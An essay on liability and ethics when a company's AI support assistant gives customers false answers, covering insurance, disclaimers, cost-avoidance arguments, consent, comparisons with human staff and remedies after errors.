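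Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to prevent errors, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose an AI assistant's false answers cost a shop $10,000 a year in claims, and an accuracy check that costs $4,000 would halve that. Without insurance, the check is worth buying because it saves $5,000. If an insurer pays all claims for a fixed premium, the shop gains nothing from the check and may skip it. If the insurer audits the assistant and lowers the premium by $5,000 when errors fall by half, the shop again has a reason to buy the check.

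Insurance may not matter for ordinary refunds. With a deductible of $1,000 per claim, the shop pays every $200 claim itself. Insurance becomes important when one wrong answer reaches thousands of customers and the insurer treats their losses as a single event.

In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a lost refund would more likely fall under professional liability cover. Meanwhile, specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors. In 2025, the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example when a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95 to 85 percent.

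That design gives companies a reason to measure accuracy before and after launch, which is useful. But if the shop's assistant has been wrong about late returns since its first day, and those errors were already part of the expected 5 percent, its performance has not fallen and the policy may not pay.

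## The ethical argument against relying on disclaimers

Even where no court would make a company pay for its assistant's false answers, it may be unfair for the company to leave its customers to bear the cost. The argument that a disclaimer does not entitle it to do so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The company invites customers to rely on its assistant.
2. It can find and prevent the assistant's errors more cheaply than they can.
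3. A general warning does not tell them which answer is wrong.
4. Whoever invites reliance and can prevent the harm more cheaply should bear its cost.
5. So a disclaimer alone does not discharge the company's duty.

The conclusion is compatible with using disclaimers and does not require an assistant that never errs. The premise about warnings answers an obvious objection, that if a banner made errors easy to spot, customers might be able to prevent the harm more easily than the company could.

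### Whether the company invites reliance

A company that puts an assistant under its own logo on its returns page, and makes its phone number harder to find, clearly wants customers to use the answers. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compares the marketing of general chatbots with their disclaimers. Microsoft promised that Bing would give people "an actual answer", but its disclaimer told them to double-check the facts before making decisions. A shop encourages customers to rely on its assistant even more strongly, because they are asking about the shop's own rules. Making them check every answer would defeat much of the assistant's purpose, as the Munich court remarked of Google's overviews.

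A company's invitation to rely on its chatbot has limits. A headphones shop does not invite medical questions, and no company invites a customer to spend an hour talking its chatbot into an 80 percent discount. A company also invites much less reliance when it puts the chatbot on a separate test page beside a staffed phone line than when it replaces the phone line with the chatbot.

Wachter and colleagues call plausible, confident output with subtle inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information "careless speech". They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to distinguish it from lying. A liar knows the truth and hides it, while careless speech comes from indifference to the truth. A model has no attitude to the truth, so in customer support the careless party has to be the company, for example one that adds a disclaimer instead of testing the answers. In a statement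 from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter complains that current incentives favour reducing companies' liability over making the technology more truthful.

The concept only partly fits a shop's assistant. Wachter and colleagues worry mainly about slow damage to science, education and shared knowledge, and they want language model providers to have a legal duty. A customer who loses a $200 refund suffers a more ordinary harm. But the duty would be easier for a shop to meet, because people disagree about what is true on many general subjects, while a shop sets its own return period.

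### Who can prevent the error more cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that when either side could have prevented an accident, the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the side that could have done so at the lowest cost. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998) explains the reasoning. If both sides could bargain at no cost, they would agree that the one who could take precautions more cheaply should take them. But nobody negotiates over possible errors before asking a question, so the courts should assign the loss to the side that would have agreed to take the precaution.

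Suppose 1,000 customers a year ask the shop about late returns. An employee could find and delete the expired holiday page in an hour, worth $40. If each customer instead spent five minutes, worth $2, checking the answer against the website, the total would be $2,000 of their time, and many would find the same expired page.

The result of the comparison is different for facts that only the customer knows. She can easily tell whether she has opened the box, but the shop can't. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that if the injurer pays for every loss, victims have no financial reason to take care. The usual remedy is a defence that reduces or removes the payment when the victim was careless. A customer who tells the assistant that her open box is sealed should not be able to claim compensation from the shop for the wrong answer she gets.

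Sometimes the model's developer could prevent the error most cheaply. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a professional who can pay to check an AI recommendation and a developer who can invest in accuracy. In this model, making the professional liable is better only if it leads to checking that matters. Once the technology is accurate enough that checking is unnecessary, it is better to make the developer liable so that it keeps improving the system. The shop resembles the professional, except that it also controls the documents behind the answers. The Cato Institute reasons similarly about securities firms that use a generic AI model, and doubts that the provider could prevent errors most cheaply in that case.

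This dispute is about how two businesses should divide the loss, and it gives neither a reason to pass the loss to the customer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accidents to warn that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that escapes the cost will invest too little in preventing it.

A more basic objection is that nobody can reliably identify the cheapest cost avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's argument that technology changes too fast and social costs are too hard to measure. Rizzo still prefers strict liability, under which the injurer pays without proof of carelessness, because it spares courts these calculations. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, ask the easier question of which side is better placed to compare the cost of accidents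 with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For errors about the shop's own rules, that side is clearly the shop, even without exact figures, because it has the chat logs, the complaints and the power to change its pages, while each customer sees one conversation.

### What a customer accepts by reading a warning

A fixed warning leaves every answer looking equally doubtful, so the premise about warnings is almost true by definition. The company can reply that the warning is only meant to let customers decide whether to take the risk.

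Adults regularly accept products and services that may fail them. They buy used phones without a guarantee and plan picnics around free weather apps. Many would rather have an instant answer that is right 95 percent of the time than wait half an hour for an employee. If the company had to stand behind every answer, these customers might pay higher prices for protection they don't want.

Medical ethicists have detailed criteria for when people validly accept a risk. They usually ask whether the patient was able to decide, had the important facts, understood them and was free to refuse. The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" leaves out important facts, such as how often the assistant errs, on which subjects and how its errors could harm the customer. Freedom to refuse may be an even bigger problem, because a customer who needs to return something has already bought it and can't take her question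 to another shop.

She may not be able to reach a person either. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the country's tax agency received more than 32 million calls in 2024–25, and just over 10 million reached an employee. The phone system sent about 8.6 million to automated services without offering callers a chance to speak to anyone.

Consent also covers only the risks that remain when the provider does its job properly. A patient who accepts a small risk of infection has not agreed to dirty instruments. Similarly, a customer who accepts that AI can err has not agreed to the shop leaving a page online after learning it is wrong.

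A company could obtain much better consent than a disclaimer provides. It could let customers choose between an instant AI answer, shown with its measured error rate for that subject, and a written answer from an employee by noon the next day, which the company promises to honour. A customer who picks the instant answer to a minor question has made a real choice. I think the company then owes her much less if the answer is wrong, because it measured its errors and offered her an alternative.

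### Treating the assistant as the company's agent

The remaining premise concerns who should pay. Cost alone is a poor guide, because it can favour whoever creates the danger. It might be cheaper for cyclists to avoid a road than for a haulage firm to train its drivers, but few people would conclude that injured cyclists should bear their own losses. The premise therefore also requires that the company invited customers to rely on the AI's answers.

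Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that an AI system is the agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it as one. A company is liable for inaccuracies in summaries written by people it hires, and it is bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name. If replacing those people with software removed the liability, companies would have a reason to choose the software even when it did the job worse. Schneier and Sanders also object to letting a company honour its assistant's statements only when that suits it.

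The argument against treating AI more leniently than employees is persuasive. It is less conclusive about errors that occur despite proper care, since employers often owe nothing for a careful employee's honest mistake. To argue that the company should pay for those errors too, Schneier and Sanders need something like the premise about cost.

Their rule would also counter a habit of blaming the machine. In a mock-jury experiment, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 people in the US divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript and lost data. Thirty-six percent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method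 of calculation, they shifted blame from it to the victim or the user. In a support chat, the customer is both. The experiment did not test disclaimers, but "AI can make mistakes" also directs attention to the machine.

### Employees also make mistakes

A company can fairly ask why its assistant should meet a standard that its employees do not. The most striking evidence comes from the Auditor General of Canada, whose auditors called the tax agency 167 times with general questions. They also asked the agency's website chatbot, Charlie, and publicly available AI tools six questions. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes Charlie as rule-based, so the chatbot did not generate its answers as a language model does.

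| Who answered | Accurate answers |
|---|---|
| Employees, on individual taxes | 17% |
| Employees, on benefits | 56% |
| Employees, on business taxes | 54% |
| Charlie | 2 of 6 |
| Public AI tools | 5 of 6 |

Six questions are too few to rank anyone. A tool that gets five of them right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 36 percent to nearly 100 percent. The 17 percent figure also makes the employees look worse than they are. In a sample of recorded calls from real taxpayers, employees were accurate on 93 percent of questions about an individual's own tax account and on 50 percent of general questions about individual taxes.

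*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* provides a more precise, live comparison of two automated systems. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3 percent of a new AI agent's interactions, against 25.9 percent for the scripted bot it replaced. Over several weeks after the launch, reviewers found errors in 12.1 percent of 13,615 consultations. Critical errors were much rarer, at 0.7 percent in a separate sample of 722 conversation segments. The paper also found that about a quarter of the factual claims in human employees' replies lacked full support in the sources available to the AI, but this is not a human error rate, because employees could see customer records that the AI could not.

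*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba in August 2024, with 647 employees and 680,676 chats. Some employees supervised an AI system on simple requests, and the others answered everything themselves. AI shortened the chats and hardly changed how often customers came back with the same problem, but it substantially lowered ratings on the requests it handled. None of these measures shows whether the answers were true. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a similar gap at the US tax authority, where a Treasury inspector found the data on chatbot performance unreliable.

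An assistant may therefore already be more accurate than the employees it replaces, at least in some services. That would justify using the assistant but not disclaiming its answers, because a company is also responsible for what its employees tell customers. The comparison with employees also strengthens the premise about cost, since correcting one page can fix every later reply from an assistant, while retraining thousands of employees takes months.

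The objection still has some force, because a company that had to pay for its assistant's mistakes but not for similar mistakes by its staff might keep using staff even if they were less accurate. The duty should therefore be the same for both. Employers can fall far short of it. The Canadian audit found that accuracy and completeness made up 9 percent of an employee's performance score, while keeping to the schedule and handling calls quickly made up 45 percent.

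### When strict duties take help away

No safeguard removes all error, so a company that must pay for every false answer may offer no assistant at all. Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses of AI would become unprofitable, and they see no reason to accommodate systems that people can't trust. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes Justice White of the US Supreme Court, who replied to a similar worry about the press that other businesses must pay for the damage they cause as a cost of doing business.

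An example from Schäfer and Schönenberger shows what is right about this argument. An activity is worth 100 to its operator, proper care costs 80, and the harm that remains even with that care is 30. If careful operators don't have to pay for the remaining harm, they gain 20 and go ahead, although the activity causes a net loss overall (100 − 80 − 30 = −10). With the figures in thousands of dollars, the activity could be a support assistant that saves a shop wages. Because some errors are unavoidable, their cost should be counted, and a shop with an effective disclaimer would ignore it.

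But the example leaves out what customers gain. Suppose the assistant also gives $40,000 worth of help to people who would otherwise get no answer. Its net benefit is then $30,000, but a shop that pays for all the harm still loses $10,000 and shuts the assistant down. Schneier and Sanders accept that outcome too quickly. The shop could charge for the service or limit the assistant to subjects where errors are rare, but neither solution always works, and a fee would exclude some of the people who need help most.

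A public body provides its service to help people, so it should count the $40,000 in full. It should also ask whether people would otherwise get no answer because of its own cuts. Canada's tax agency cut its contact-centre staff from 7,782 to 4,547 in two years, and the share of calls answered within 15 minutes fell from 70 to 18 percent.

### A wrong opening time, a wrong refund rule and a wrong medicine

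Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the shop closes at eight, but it closes at six. The shop could easily have prevented the error, since its opening hours are in one record. But the customer has lost only a short trip, worth perhaps $10, and processing a claim could cost more than that. The shop owes her an apology and a corrected record, but I don't think it has to compensate customers for every wasted trip. Relying on a disclaimer does little harm in this case, even though the disclaimer is of little use.

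The argument applies most clearly to a false refund rule, such as the "60 days" that cost the customer with sealed headphones her $200 refund. She asked the shop about its own policy, the shop could have prevented the error for a few dollars, and a banner would have given her no reason to doubt this answer in particular. The shop can also fully repair the harm by accepting the return.

Suppose a pharmacy's assistant wrongly tells a customer that she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. Paying her afterwards would not restore her health. Some missed legal deadlines can't be undone either, since a company can't extend a court's time limit for an appeal the way it can extend its own return period. Tax errors can also be costly. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) warns that incorrect answers from the US tax authority's chat services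 could lead people to file incorrect returns.

In such cases the duty to bear the cost is not enough, and the company has to keep the answer from reaching the customer. It can use text that a pharmacist or lawyer has approved, or pass the question to one. Even a company with no medical knowledge can have its assistant decline to answer. If the customer needs to decide tonight, the reply should direct her to a medical helpline that is open now.

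### What the company owes after an error

When a company discovers a false answer, it should first correct the source, because the assistant may be repeating the error to other customers. It should then search the chat logs for everyone who received the answer and contact those with approaching deadlines before the rest. If some customers left no contact details, a notice on the website and in the chat window may still reach them.

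Organisations don't always correct wrong information they have given people, even after finding the error. The Auditor General of Canada found that when the tax agency's own reviewers identified wrong information in a call, nobody corrected it with the caller.

Compensating only the customers who complain also gives the company too little reason to prevent errors. Suppose a false answer costs 100 customers $200 each and ten of them complain. The company pays $2,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $5,000 on checking the answer, even though that would have prevented the whole $20,000 loss. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe the standard remedy when only some victims recover their losses, which is to multiply the damages by the inverse of the share who do, here by ten. Contacting and compensating all 100 customers gives the company the same incentive, and the money goes to the people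 who lost it.

Honouring the answer is the simplest remedy when the company can do it. It is harder to justify for the customer with the opened headphones, who may have lost only the postage, because a full refund could leave her better off than a true answer would have. But nobody can be sure what the staff would have decided, and the shop created the confusion, so I would give her the benefit of the doubt. The customer who manipulated a chatbot into an 80 percent discount has no such claim. The company should invite customers who were wrongly told "no" to apply again, even if the normal period has ended.

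If the assistant has also acted on its mistake, for example by cancelling the wrong order, it should not quietly reverse the action. The customer may already have bought a replacement, and restoring the order would then create a second problem. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents recover from errors, includes a review of whether the agent explained the error before correcting it and whether the user agreed to the correction.

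### Customers who are least able to check

Disclaimers tell customers to verify answers, but verifying costs some customers far more than others. Suppose a $200 refund depends on an answer with a 5 percent chance of error, so a reliable check is worth up to $10. Nine customers in ten can check for $1 and have good reason to. The tenth reads poorly or doesn't speak the language well, and it would cost her $30 to take time off or find a relative to help. She reasonably doesn't check, so she bears a risk of error that the others can avoid. The average cost of checking is $3.90, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that its customers can protect themselves.

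Phoning to check is also hard for some people. Nine minutes into one call that the Canadian auditors reviewed, a 90-year-old was still struggling to find the answers to the agency's identity questions.

People in distress may also struggle to check a chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada about bereavement fares on the day his grandmother died, when it was unreasonable to expect him to compare two pages of a website. A company can predict that questions about bereavement, debt, illness or fraud will often come from people in distress. It should check those answers most strictly and offer a human agent at the start of the conversation.

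Waiting until the customer is upset to bring in an employee is a poor substitute for handing over problems the AI can't solve. In the Alibaba experiment, Wang and colleagues found that employees preserved the quality of service when they took over because a problem was beyond the AI's ability. They did less well when the system called them in because the customer was already frustrated, sending fewer messages and making less effort to find a solution. They did better when they chose to step in early.

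The same customers may also gain the most from a good assistant, which can explain a rule simply, in their own language, at any hour. Removing it could leave them with a page of terms they can't read. A company serves them better by keeping the assistant and having it state the rule in simple words, ask about one fact at a time, and offer to have an employee confirm the answer before they act on it.
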